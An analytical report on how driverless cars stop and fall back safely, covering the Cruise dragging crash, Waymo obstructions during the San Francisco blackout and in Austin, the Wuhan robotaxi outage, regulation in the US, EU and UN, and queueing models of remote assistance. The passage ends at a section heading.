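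Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and explained the second movement in its recall notice to NHTSA. The car's collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying put. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

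Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once per 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet could test for years without having one. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does now, would average one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

A stopped car is usually safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, but it should move there only if it can do so without hurting anyone. Suppose that staying in a busy lane causes 3 units of harm and dragging a trapped person causes 1,000. The car should then stay put if there is more than a 0.3% chance that someone is underneath. After the car hits a pedestrian it can no longer detect, the chance is far higher.

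The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. It said that Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended with the initial stop. Up to that point, the fallback seemed to have worked. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it and the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

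Later summaries of the crash differ on what caused the harm. In a table, Tandon and colleagues write that an autonomous vehicle dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her. Elsewhere, apparently about the same crash, they write that the vehicle classified the situation as unsafe and that its sudden stop caused more harm. The official accounts support the opposite conclusion, that the car should have stayed where it first stopped and caused further injury by moving to find a better place.

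### The blocked ambulance in Austin

At about 2 a.m. on Sunday 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026), a trade-press account drawn from other media, reports three deaths and more than a dozen injuries. Footage showed a Waymo car sideways across the road, temporarily keeping emergency vehicles from reaching the scene. An Austin police officer soon arrived and moved it.

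Tandon and colleagues say the blocked vehicle belonged to the emergency medical services and treat the incident as a case where the fallback failed. The footage alone can't establish that failure. The car may have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), stopped to wait for a remote assistant, or got stuck while turning round in a closed street. It was standing across the road, so it was quite possibly in the middle of a turn. Each cause would need a different repair. Waymo did not immediately reply to Land Line's request for a response.

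The evidence about harm is also limited. Land Line does not report the length of the delay or link it to any death or worsened injury, but an obstruction of a minute or two could matter to someone who is losing blood. A safety record can also miss such an event, since Waymo's crash statistics would not count it if the car touched nothing.

Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told Land Line that a car that can't handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis should be taken out of service until the company proves that it can. That would prevent further obstruction, but if people drove the same miles as Waymo's fleet, they would have about 12 more injury crashes a week, based on the company's published figures. To compare the two harms, a regulator would need to know how often the cars delay emergency crews and for how long. A narrower measure, such as keeping the cars out of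 nightlife districts in the early hours, might prevent much of the obstruction with fewer added crashes.

### What a list of incidents can show

The incidents that Tandon and colleagues collected from news reports, city documents and a court case make up a list of 11 entries. They sort these by the part of the driving process that failed:

- **Perception.** The vehicle fails to recognise what is there, such as an emergency scene or a downed power line.
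- **Planning.** It recognises enough but chooses a bad action or stopping place. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
- **Control.** It does not carry out a suitable movement, such as clearing the lane before it stops.

Control failures appear in seven entries, planning failures in six and perception failures in five, and seven entries involve two of these types. The labels are only as reliable as the public descriptions they are based on. For example, Tandon and colleagues class a 2023 incident in which ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco as a control failure, but the cars could have stopped the same way with steering and brakes that worked perfectly.

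The Austin storm shows why it helps to separate the decision to stop from the choice of where to stop. The cars stopped as a safety response to the weather, which may have been right, but they blocked traffic and, according to Tandon and colleagues, limited how far ahead human drivers could see. Stopping in a better place would have avoided both problems without requiring the cars to drive through the storm.

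In seven entries on the list, a vehicle stopped suddenly or stood in someone's way, while in the other four, the problem was that it moved. Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, one drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, another briefly moved forward during a different traffic stop, and the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. If developers just made their cars less likely to stop, they might prevent some incidents like the first seven but cause more like the other four.

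The list can't be used to estimate how often such events happen or what usually goes wrong. Tandon and colleagues selected cases in which stopping or interaction with people had gone wrong, so the list does not include stops that prevented a crash. Five of the 11 entries come from a single report on a legislative hearing. One concerns a food-delivery robot, and another covers repeated stops in San Francisco that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars.

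By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. This count is better evidence of a recurring problem than a few widely shared videos, but it depends on whether busy crews filed reports. Calculating a rate would also require the number of emergency calls on which crews encountered a driverless car. A fair comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines, would require the same rate for them.

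Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars learn to recognise people with authority, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from a person when their own rules don't cover a situation. These abilities would address a gap, since an officer can tell a human driver to back up and expect it to happen within seconds. They would also create new ways to fail, because a car would have to distinguish a police officer's gestures from those of a bystander who waves it on, and determine who is entitled to give it spoken instructions.

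### Emergency scenes as ordinary driving

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. He described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026).

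Morrison rejected the defence that emergency scenes are too unusual to expect a car to handle, writing that they "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He is right about a large fleet. If a robotaxi encountered an emergency scene once per 10,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would encounter 400 a week, and something would still go wrong in four of them if the cars handled 99% well. By Koopman's definition, these scenes could still be edge cases for the software if the training data contained too few of them, but the label would then describe a gap that the developer should fill and wouldn't excuse the result.

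Morrison also called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the kind of fault that ISO 21448 covers. A developer therefore can't answer the charge by showing that every sensor and computer worked as designed.

The letter does not name companies, give the number of incidents or specify what level of performance would satisfy NHTSA. The agency said it would schedule meetings with the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against any that did not address significant safety concerns. It did not ask the developers to publish their answers, so outsiders have little to check later performance against.

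NHTSA has also started to develop national performance standards for automated driving and to draft new safety guidance, according to its press release about the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. On 31 July it opened a public docket for the guidance, which will replace advice from 2017. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency will release draft chapters one at a time and combine them after public comment. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapter topics include roadworks, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and interactions with emergency responders.

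The guidance will be voluntary. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, so the final version is unlikely to appear within a year of a letter that called for immediate action. NHTSA can act sooner on individual defects, as it has done with school buses.

### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

A regulator has to define success before it can measure how often fallbacks succeed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the current definition is too weak. In an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he proposes splitting the minimal risk condition (MRC) into two terms.

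- The **attainable MRC** is the state the car can reach, given the limits of its automated driving system (ADS), the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The **expected MRC** is the state the car should reach, given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. Limits of the ADS don't lower this expectation.

At a minimum, the expected minimal risk condition requires the car to stop outside any active traffic lane, unless the surroundings or a part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system prevent it from doing so.

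| What happens | What the ADS can attain | What the floor expects |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | A stop in the lane | A stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | A stop in the lane | A stop in the lane |
| A deer strike destroys important sensors | A stop in the lane | A stop on the shoulder |

After the deer strike, stopping in the lane may well be the best choice, and Smith does not want the car to drive blindly towards the shoulder. He still wants the stop to count as a failure of the ADS, because the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder. He adds that such a failure does not always deserve condemnation, since engineers expect every system to fail occasionally.

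Smith mainly argues that SAE International's Level 4 loses its meaning without a minimum standard for the MRC. If the MRC is whatever state a system can reach, every system that can stop always reaches it. A car that can only brake in its own lane when a driver fails to take over would qualify as Level 4, although engineers have long used such a car as the standard example of Level 3. A weak backup power supply would also lower the standard the car must meet, which gives developers the wrong incentive.

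The counterargument is that an in-lane stop is sometimes the only option or the best one. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists five such cases. Smith's minimum standard allows for two of them, the broken axle and the flooded road, because the vehicle or the road prevents a better stop. Under that standard, stops caused by the two sensor problems would count as failures. A stop caused by the loss of main power probably would too, if the car's backup supply was too small. The consortium and Smith might both want the car to stop in its lane in all five cases, but they would disagree about whether every stop was a success.

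Other objections are harder to answer. Smith concedes that it is difficult to separate the ADS from the rest of the vehicle, and asks which one a brake actuator belongs to. A floor based on lanes also ignores other bad stopping places, such as across the exit of a fire station, which may be outside every active lane. And a developer under pressure to get cars out of traffic might program them to move when they should stay still, as Cruise's car did. The floor could allow for this by counting a person under the car as part of the surroundings that prevent a move, but the ADS would first have to detect the person.

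Much of the trouble on city streets also comes from pauses that developers would not call an MRC. A rule about where a minimal risk manoeuvre ends would not cover a car that has paused to wait for a remote assistant. Smith applied his argument to these pauses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars standing in junctions and traffic lanes. He wrote that Level 3 is arguably the better classification for a system that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not.

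This comparison with a human driver is useful because it covers both kinds of stop. It would need a time limit to be enforceable, since human drivers also hesitate for a few seconds at an unfamiliar junction. It would also help to vary the limit by situation, with almost no tolerance on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

Changing the definition would affect what developers can claim when they describe a car as Level 4, and which stops they can report as successful. It could also have legal effects wherever lawmakers have used SAE International's terms. It would not by itself force any company to improve its cars, because J3016 imposes no requirements.

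### What European law requires

European law requires more than a bare stop, though it does not fix a stopping place either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026, sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. In its original wording, a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must stop in the "safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. The car should aim to slow down at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless it has a severe failure.

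The word "possible" leaves Smith's question open. A car that has lost its sensors may comply by stopping in the lane if the word means possible for its ADS in its present condition, but not if it means possible for a working ADS in the same car on the same road. The regulation allows for reduced braking or steering performance, which fits Smith's exception for damage to the rest of the vehicle, but its section on the manoeuvre does not address lost sensors separately.

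During normal driving, the ADS must adapt to traffic, for instance by not disrupting its flow. It must also interact safely with police officers and emergency workers, and detect emergency vehicles and respond to them appropriately. These duties apply within the car's operational design domain (ODD), and emergency scenes can occur in almost any city ODD. A car that blocked an ambulance in Europe could therefore breach the regulation even if its stop reduced the risk of a crash.

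The regulation's accident clause could be read to allow what the Cruise car did, which was to stop and then pull over. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop the vehicle and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Its own checks or a human operator must confirm that the car is in a safe state before it resumes normal operation, but the clause does not require this confirmation before the manoeuvre. The regulation also requires the ADS to give the highest priority to protecting human life, so an approval authority could reasonably find that a car that dragged someone had broken the rules. Still, the accident clause would be clearer if it required the car to stay still until a check had ruled out a trapped person.

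In its definition of an operator's tasks, the Commission also allows a person in the car or at a remote office to request that a badly placed car move slowly to a better place nearby after the manoeuvre, using whatever still works. The ADS continues to do the driving, at no more than 6 km/h (just under 4 mph). At that speed, a car covers 10 metres in about six seconds, which could be enough to let an ambulance through. However, the regulation does not explain how this fits with its rule that the car must stay stopped until the cause of the stop is gone.

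### What the UN regulation settles

UN Regulation No. 185 could apply in many more countries, but it is not yet law. After the UN forum's vote in June, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft text to the underlying treaty's member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. Countries can also decline to apply it.

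The regulation sets few tests with fixed pass marks. According to Japan's representative, it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in service (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The general standard, according to UN News (2026), is that the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

Much of the discussion about safe stops concerns a separate guidance document meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the regulation. The UN forum was due to receive the guidance in November 2026 and plans to adopt it in March 2027. The table separates the regulation from proposals for the guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them.

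| Question | Regulation | Proposals for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the car stop? | It says when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but sets no end state | Examples range from the car's own lane to the nearest parking spot |
| May the car hold up traffic? | Not unreasonably | Normal interaction is acceptable, such as merging or waiting to turn |
| Must the manufacturer report a badly placed stop? | No, on SAE International's reading | A July 2026 draft removed the provisions on stop location |

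The regulation's most direct rule on cars that block streets is the duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, but its effect depends on what counts as unreasonable. In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed wording to make clear that the duty doesn't forbid ordinary driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) gives examples such as joining a motorway, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic, all of which may require other drivers to adjust. The clarification is sensible, because a car can hardly drive without ever delaying anyone. It is less useful for judging a car that stops in a lane for ten minutes because it can't determine how to proceed.

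It has been harder to agree on where the car should stop. An April 2026 proposal recommended leaving out any explanation of the end states because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts had not fully explored how fallback would differ between systems with and without a person ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs also records a proposal by SAE International that both kinds of system should aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their ODD. This comes close to Smith's floor, at least for ODD exits. A Canadian proposal of September 2026 would require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. This duty would expose a system that can only stop where it is and so has no choice to make.

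#### The reporting gap

The regulation requires manufacturers to report cases in which an ADS fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, SAE International raised the concern in April 2026 that this requirement doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. In its view, the requirement also doesn't cover conflicts with other road users while the car is stopping successfully.

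Suppose a car loses a sensor, pulls over as its manufacturer intended, and stops across the exit of a fire station. The manufacturer would not have to report this as a failed fallback, though it might have to report the event for another reason, such as a crash. A regulator counting failed fallbacks could then see a very high success rate for a fleet whose stops regularly caused obstructions.

Delegates amended the fallback requirements before the June vote, so SAE International's reading of the April text may not match the final version in every detail. But the working group's July guidance draft did not close the gap. The group removed the provisions on the choice of stopping place and kept the focus on whether the car does what its safety case describes. It postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision with the parked car. Even that question would not cover a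 parked car that delays an ambulance without a collision.

Manufacturers could supply the missing information without much new equipment. The European regulation of 2022 requires the ADS to record when every minimal risk manoeuvre starts and when the car comes to a stop, along with the reason, time and GPS position. An authority could compare those positions with maps of traffic lanes, tram tracks and fire stations. If it also knew how long each stop lasted, it could calculate how often the fleet blocks these places and for how long.

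The UN working group has listed mitigated risk conditions, emergency vehicles and remote assistance as topics for its next phase. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions, including how to define a mitigated risk condition and what a car must do after reaching one. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Until then, manufacturers will largely answer these questions themselves in their safety cases, and approval authorities will decide whether to accept their answers.

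### China, the United States and the states

China's requirement is more concrete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard of July 2026 requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre if the person in the driver's seat fails to take over. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It is easier to test whether a car can change lanes than whether it stops in the safest possible place, although the car's software must still determine when a lane change is appropriate.

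The United States does not belong to the treaty behind Regulation No. 185, but it does belong to a parallel agreement under which the UN forum has drawn up a companion technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to begin a national process to adopt all or part of such a text, and must explain why if they find they cannot. The UN vote therefore did not change what an American robotaxi has to do when it stops.

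States have moved faster, mainly because their emergency crews have to deal with the cars. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new Texas regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. A police officer can use a response plan to find out whom to call and how to move the car. This would shorten an obstruction like the one in Austin but would not prevent it.

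Assembly Bill 1777, a law California passed in 2024, could prevent some obstructions. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that marks off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The cars do not have to recognise the emergency scene themselves, which helps when their software misidentifies it with high confidence. The measure works best for long incidents such as large fires. After a shooting, the first ambulance may be on its way before anyone has had time to draw a boundary on a map, and a car that is already stuck may be unable to leave.

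## When one event affects many vehicles at once

A company that staffs its remote-assistance office for an average day assumes that its cars get into trouble independently of one another. Suppose it has 1,000 cars on the road, and each has a 1% chance of needing help in any ten-minute window. The office then gets 10 requests per window on average. If the cars are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is:

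√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

Most windows have between 7 and 13 requests. An office that could answer 30 per window would seem to have more than enough staff, because requests would exceed 30 by chance alone only about once in 300 years.

Now suppose that in one window out of 10,000, or about once every ten weeks, a single event makes 300 of the cars ask for help together. The average rises by 300/10,000, to about 10.03 requests per window, and even the standard deviation rises only to 4.3. A manager who compared monthly averages would see no difference. But in that one window the office gets about 307 requests, ten times as many as it can answer.

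A common-cause event is one that makes many vehicles, or several backup parts of one vehicle, fail together. It doesn't have to be dangerous for any single car. For example, a robotaxi that comes to a dark traffic light on an ordinary day can ask a remote assistant about it and drive on a few seconds later.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers, Fortune reports. Traffic lights failed along major roads, police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of them entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m.

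Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Early in the blackout, the cars mostly did this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. As the blackout continued into the evening, these requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of a junction, and other drivers had to swerve round them.

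Data that Waymo had to submit to the state's Public Utilities Commission show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo first refused to disclose the figure, claiming it was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes the stops as lasting two minutes or more, but it also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stopped, which cannot be right for a fleet of 1,000. The cars that entered the area stopped about twice each on average.

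The figure works out to roughly one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 crossings of dark signals, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere, for example behind another stopped car.

The city then had trouble reaching Waymo. City emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

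Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Some could not get back by themselves, and a Waymo spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two more.

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the night. Its representatives apologised and said that a surge in requests had caused the slow answers on both the assistance system and the hotline. They said that the company had since updated the software, improved staffing for major incidents and set up a form of triage. They would not say how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to guarantee faster answers. Without knowing how long the cars obstructed traffic,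 nobody outside Waymo can estimate what harm the stoppages did beyond the few cases that emergency crews reported.

### A management failure or a software failure

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many robotaxis at once. Waymo's account mostly supports this. The cars could cross dark junctions, but many were waiting for replies to their requests for help.

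The software still mattered because it determined how many confirmation requests needed answers. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With a few dozen cars, such checks create very little work. The company only began adapting them to a fleet of hundreds after the blackout, so it had apparently let the number of possible requests grow without working out how many could arrive at once.

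Some experts suspected at first that the cars had lost contact with the office, because the blackout had also disrupted phone networks. Smith raised this possibility too, along with the possibilities that the cars had rejected every suggestion the assistants made or that Waymo had managed the queue of requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo has since described a backlog and has not mentioned lost connections, so an overloaded office is the most likely main cause. However, Waymo has not published the request logs that would show whether some cars were also offline.

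Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A remote-assistance system that treats each car as independent will handle such a jam poorly. A resident told Fortune about seeing five Waymo cars crowding one junction. If five cars in a line all request help, the last car can't move until the cars ahead of it do, even if an assistant answers it first. Answering the front car first means the whole line can advance. Handling requests in order of arrival ignores where each car is in the line.

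### How the backlog grows

A simple model shows how a shortage of assistants can stop half a fleet. Its numbers are invented because Waymo has not published how often its cars requested help that night or how long each answer took.

Suppose 300 cars are in the outage area. Each drives for 10 minutes on average before it needs an answer from an assistant, then stands still until it gets one. There are 30 assistants, and each answer takes 2 minutes.

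1. The assistants can answer 30 / 2 = 15 requests a minute.
2. At first all 300 cars are driving, so they send 300 / 10 = 30 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer.
3. The line of waiting cars grows. A car that is waiting doesn't send new requests, so the flow of requests falls.
4. The line stops growing when requests and answers balance at 15 a minute. This happens when 15 × 10 = 150 cars are driving.
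5. The other 150 cars are standing still. Since 15 of them start moving every minute, each stands for 150 / 15 = 10 minutes on average. For 8 of those minutes it is waiting for an assistant to become free.

Engineers call this a closed queue because the same cars keep rejoining it. In this example, about 100 cars are stopped ten minutes after the lights fail, and about 143 after half an hour.

The only sign of the problem is how long the cars wait before an assistant looks at their request. The manager of this office might miss it, because every assistant is busy and each answer takes two minutes, as usual.

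Small changes to the inputs have large effects:

| Change to the example | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 10 minutes |
| 40 assistants | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 50 assistants | 50 | 2 minutes |
| A request every 20 minutes of driving | 27 | 2 minutes |
| 150 cars in the area | 25 | 2 minutes |
| A request every 5 minutes of driving | 225 | 15 minutes |

These figures leave out random variation, which would make the two-minute stops slightly longer. A jam can also make itself worse, because a stopped robotaxi that blocks a lane is an obstacle that the robotaxis behind it may also have to ask about. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, described something similar to KQED, saying that when the first car in a long line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". The last row shows that if this doubles the rate of requests, three-quarters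 of the fleet comes to a standstill.

### Lost connections and shared software

Events other than blackouts can also stop many vehicles at once. In August 2023, ten Cruise robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said that phones at a music festival on the other side of the city had slowed its wireless connection to the cars. If that is right, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the messages were late.

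The following month, Bay Area lawmakers urged NHTSA to collect data on how driverless cars respond when traffic signals and phone networks fail, according to the Office of Congressman Kevin Mullin (2023). After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that "this is not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

A larger stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, at around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. More than 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes it as the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to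 get out. One passenger saw a message on a screen saying that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people spent nearly two hours inside the cars.

The police reported no injuries. A summary by Caixin Global (2026) describes minor collisions, but CNN Portugal's *Deixaram passageiros retidos após imobilização repentina* (2026) reports none.

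The cause is also uncertain. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The police have not confirmed this. If it is true, each car worked as designed, and the rule was harmful because every car followed it within the same few minutes. A single car stopped on a ring road needs one rescue crew, but if 100 cars stop, ten crews that each take 20 minutes per car can clear only 30 cars an hour, so passengers in the last car wait more than three hours.

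After the breakdown of about 100 cars, China's regulators stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry in April. This kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities, including competitors whose cars had kept working. The regulators also ordered a safety review, which ended in late June. CNN Portugal, citing Bloomberg, reports that permits resumed gradually in some cities in July. By 3 August, Apollo Go was again taking passengers in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

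Every car in a fleet may also run the same software, but a shared fault doesn't always affect every car at once. The school-bus fault of 2025 affected more than 3,000 Waymo cars, but they met buses at different times, so the errors were spread over weeks and engineers could notice them and respond. A fault in a central server, by contrast, can stop every car within a minute. Sending a new release to part of the fleet first protects against faults like the school-bus one, but not against the failure of a server that both the old and new releases depend on.

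### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, a fireworks display over the Golden Gate Bridge drew nearly 100,000 people, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. Heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped a number of Waymo cars, some for so long that their batteries ran out. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports that tow trucks had to remove several cars, and that bystanders saw others stuck in a roundabout or stopped in long lines.

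Reports differ on the size of the jam. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) says it affected around a dozen Waymo cars, while KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) says more than 30 were stuck in the event's only parking area. Nobody has published how many cars ran out of power.

A flat battery makes an obstruction much harder to clear. A car waiting for advice can leave as soon as the advice arrives, but one without power needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. The cars' batteries are likely to run low at about the same time. An electric car that draws 3 kilowatts while standing still uses 9 kilowatt-hours in three hours. Cars that have been in service all day may all have less than that left when they join the same jam, and the chargers may be beyond it.

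This event was scheduled in advance. Waymo had reduced its service near the waterfront and placed a representative in the city's emergency centre, yet its cars still got stuck. An operator could require a larger reserve for any car it sends towards a big crowd, but this would leave fewer cars available on a busy evening.

### Backup parts that fail together

The same reasoning applies inside a single car. Suppose a car has two braking computers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being out of action when the car needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are out is:

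0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes, such as water leaking into both computers or the same bug in each. The factor β is the share of a part's failures that also disable its backup. If p is the failure probability of each part, the chance of losing both is:

β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β at 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.000000009. The total is about 1 in 200,000, so a joint failure is 500 times as likely as it would be if the computers failed independently. Almost all of that risk comes from the first term, so adding a third identical computer would hardly reduce it, while halving the share of common causes would cut it in half.

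β is hard to determine because joint failures are rare. Engineers have few to count, so they usually have to estimate it from the design. A value that seems cautious, such as 5%, can still be far too low.

A backup phone network helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose a car uses two networks, each unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the car is cut off 0.01% of the time. If a fifth of the outages are shared, it is cut off about 0.2% of the time, or 20 times as often. That is only about 18 hours a year, but most of those hours may fall in blackouts and other disasters, when masts on both networks lose power and many other cars need help too.

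### Taking cars off the road early

Koopman argues that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. In the queue example, halving the number of cars in the area reduces the number standing still from 150 to 25.

Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that they had not cancelled trips immediately because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The company decided to suspend service when it became clear that PG&E had been too optimistic about when power would return. The company's own queue for remote assistants would have been a better guide to when to suspend than the utility's forecast. In the example, the wait for a free assistant passes one minute within three minutes of the lights failing. An operator could automatically stop accepting new trips at that point, though it would sometimes lose an hour's business unnecessarily.

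Waymo has since paused service in advance at least once. Days after the blackout, it paused its San Francisco service again when forecasters warned of a storm with possible flash floods and power cuts, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. It could not do the same for an earthquake, which comes without such warning.

Suspending service also causes problems during the emergency. On the night of the blackout, the city's light rail and the regional Bay Area Rapid Transit trains had cut their service too, so people needed other ways to travel. A car recalled to its depot may have to cross a dozen more dark junctions and send help requests at several of them. Parking at the nearest kerb avoids this if the car can reach a free space without help.

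### Fewer questions and a better order

Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, halving the number of questions almost clears the queue without extra staff. Unlike hiring, the change also works at once for every car in the area.

But when cars send fewer questions to assistants, people check fewer of their decisions. Suppose the assistants' answers prevented one crash per 100,000 crossings of dark junctions. Dropping the questions on a night with 7,000 crossings would then cause 0.07 extra crashes on average, which may be worth accepting to keep streets open to ambulances. If the answers prevented one crash per 1,000 crossings, dropping the questions would cause about seven. Waymo could estimate the real rate from its logs by counting how often an assistant stopped a car that was about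 to make a mistake.

A car that knows about the outage still has to work out what to do at each junction. Police officers were directing traffic at some dark signals on 20 December, and treating those junctions as four-way stops would have been wrong. Waymo's update is also a form of per-case handling, which prepares the fleet for the next blackout but does much less for a flood or a crowd.

Triage means choosing which cars to help first when assistants can't help them all at once. In the example, 120 cars are waiting for an assistant at any time. If 12 of them are blocking a junction or a fire engine, the office can put them first, start on all 12 within a minute and answer the last one within three. This adds no capacity, so the other cars wait slightly longer. The office also needs to know which cars are doing harm, and the first people to know may be callers on hold. Since July 2026,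 California has required companies to answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds. That quick answer would be more useful if the hotline had its own staff who could move a car's request to the front of the queue.

An assistant could also answer one question for many cars. If five robotaxis at a dark junction each send a query about whether the signal is out, all five need the same answer. Sharing it would reduce the load when it is highest, but one mistake could then release every car at the junction. Shared answers would therefore suit facts about a place better than decisions about when to go.

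More staff would help as well. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company forecasts demand and can increase the number of assistants to match it. That system evidently fell short in December, and Waymo did not tell the committee how many people it had added since. The number of people available to physically move cars is another constraint. Participants at the hearing also discussed using workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled robotaxis. These workers would be nearby and numerous, but useful mainly for simple jobs, such as closing a door or setting out cones.

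### Limiting what one event can stop

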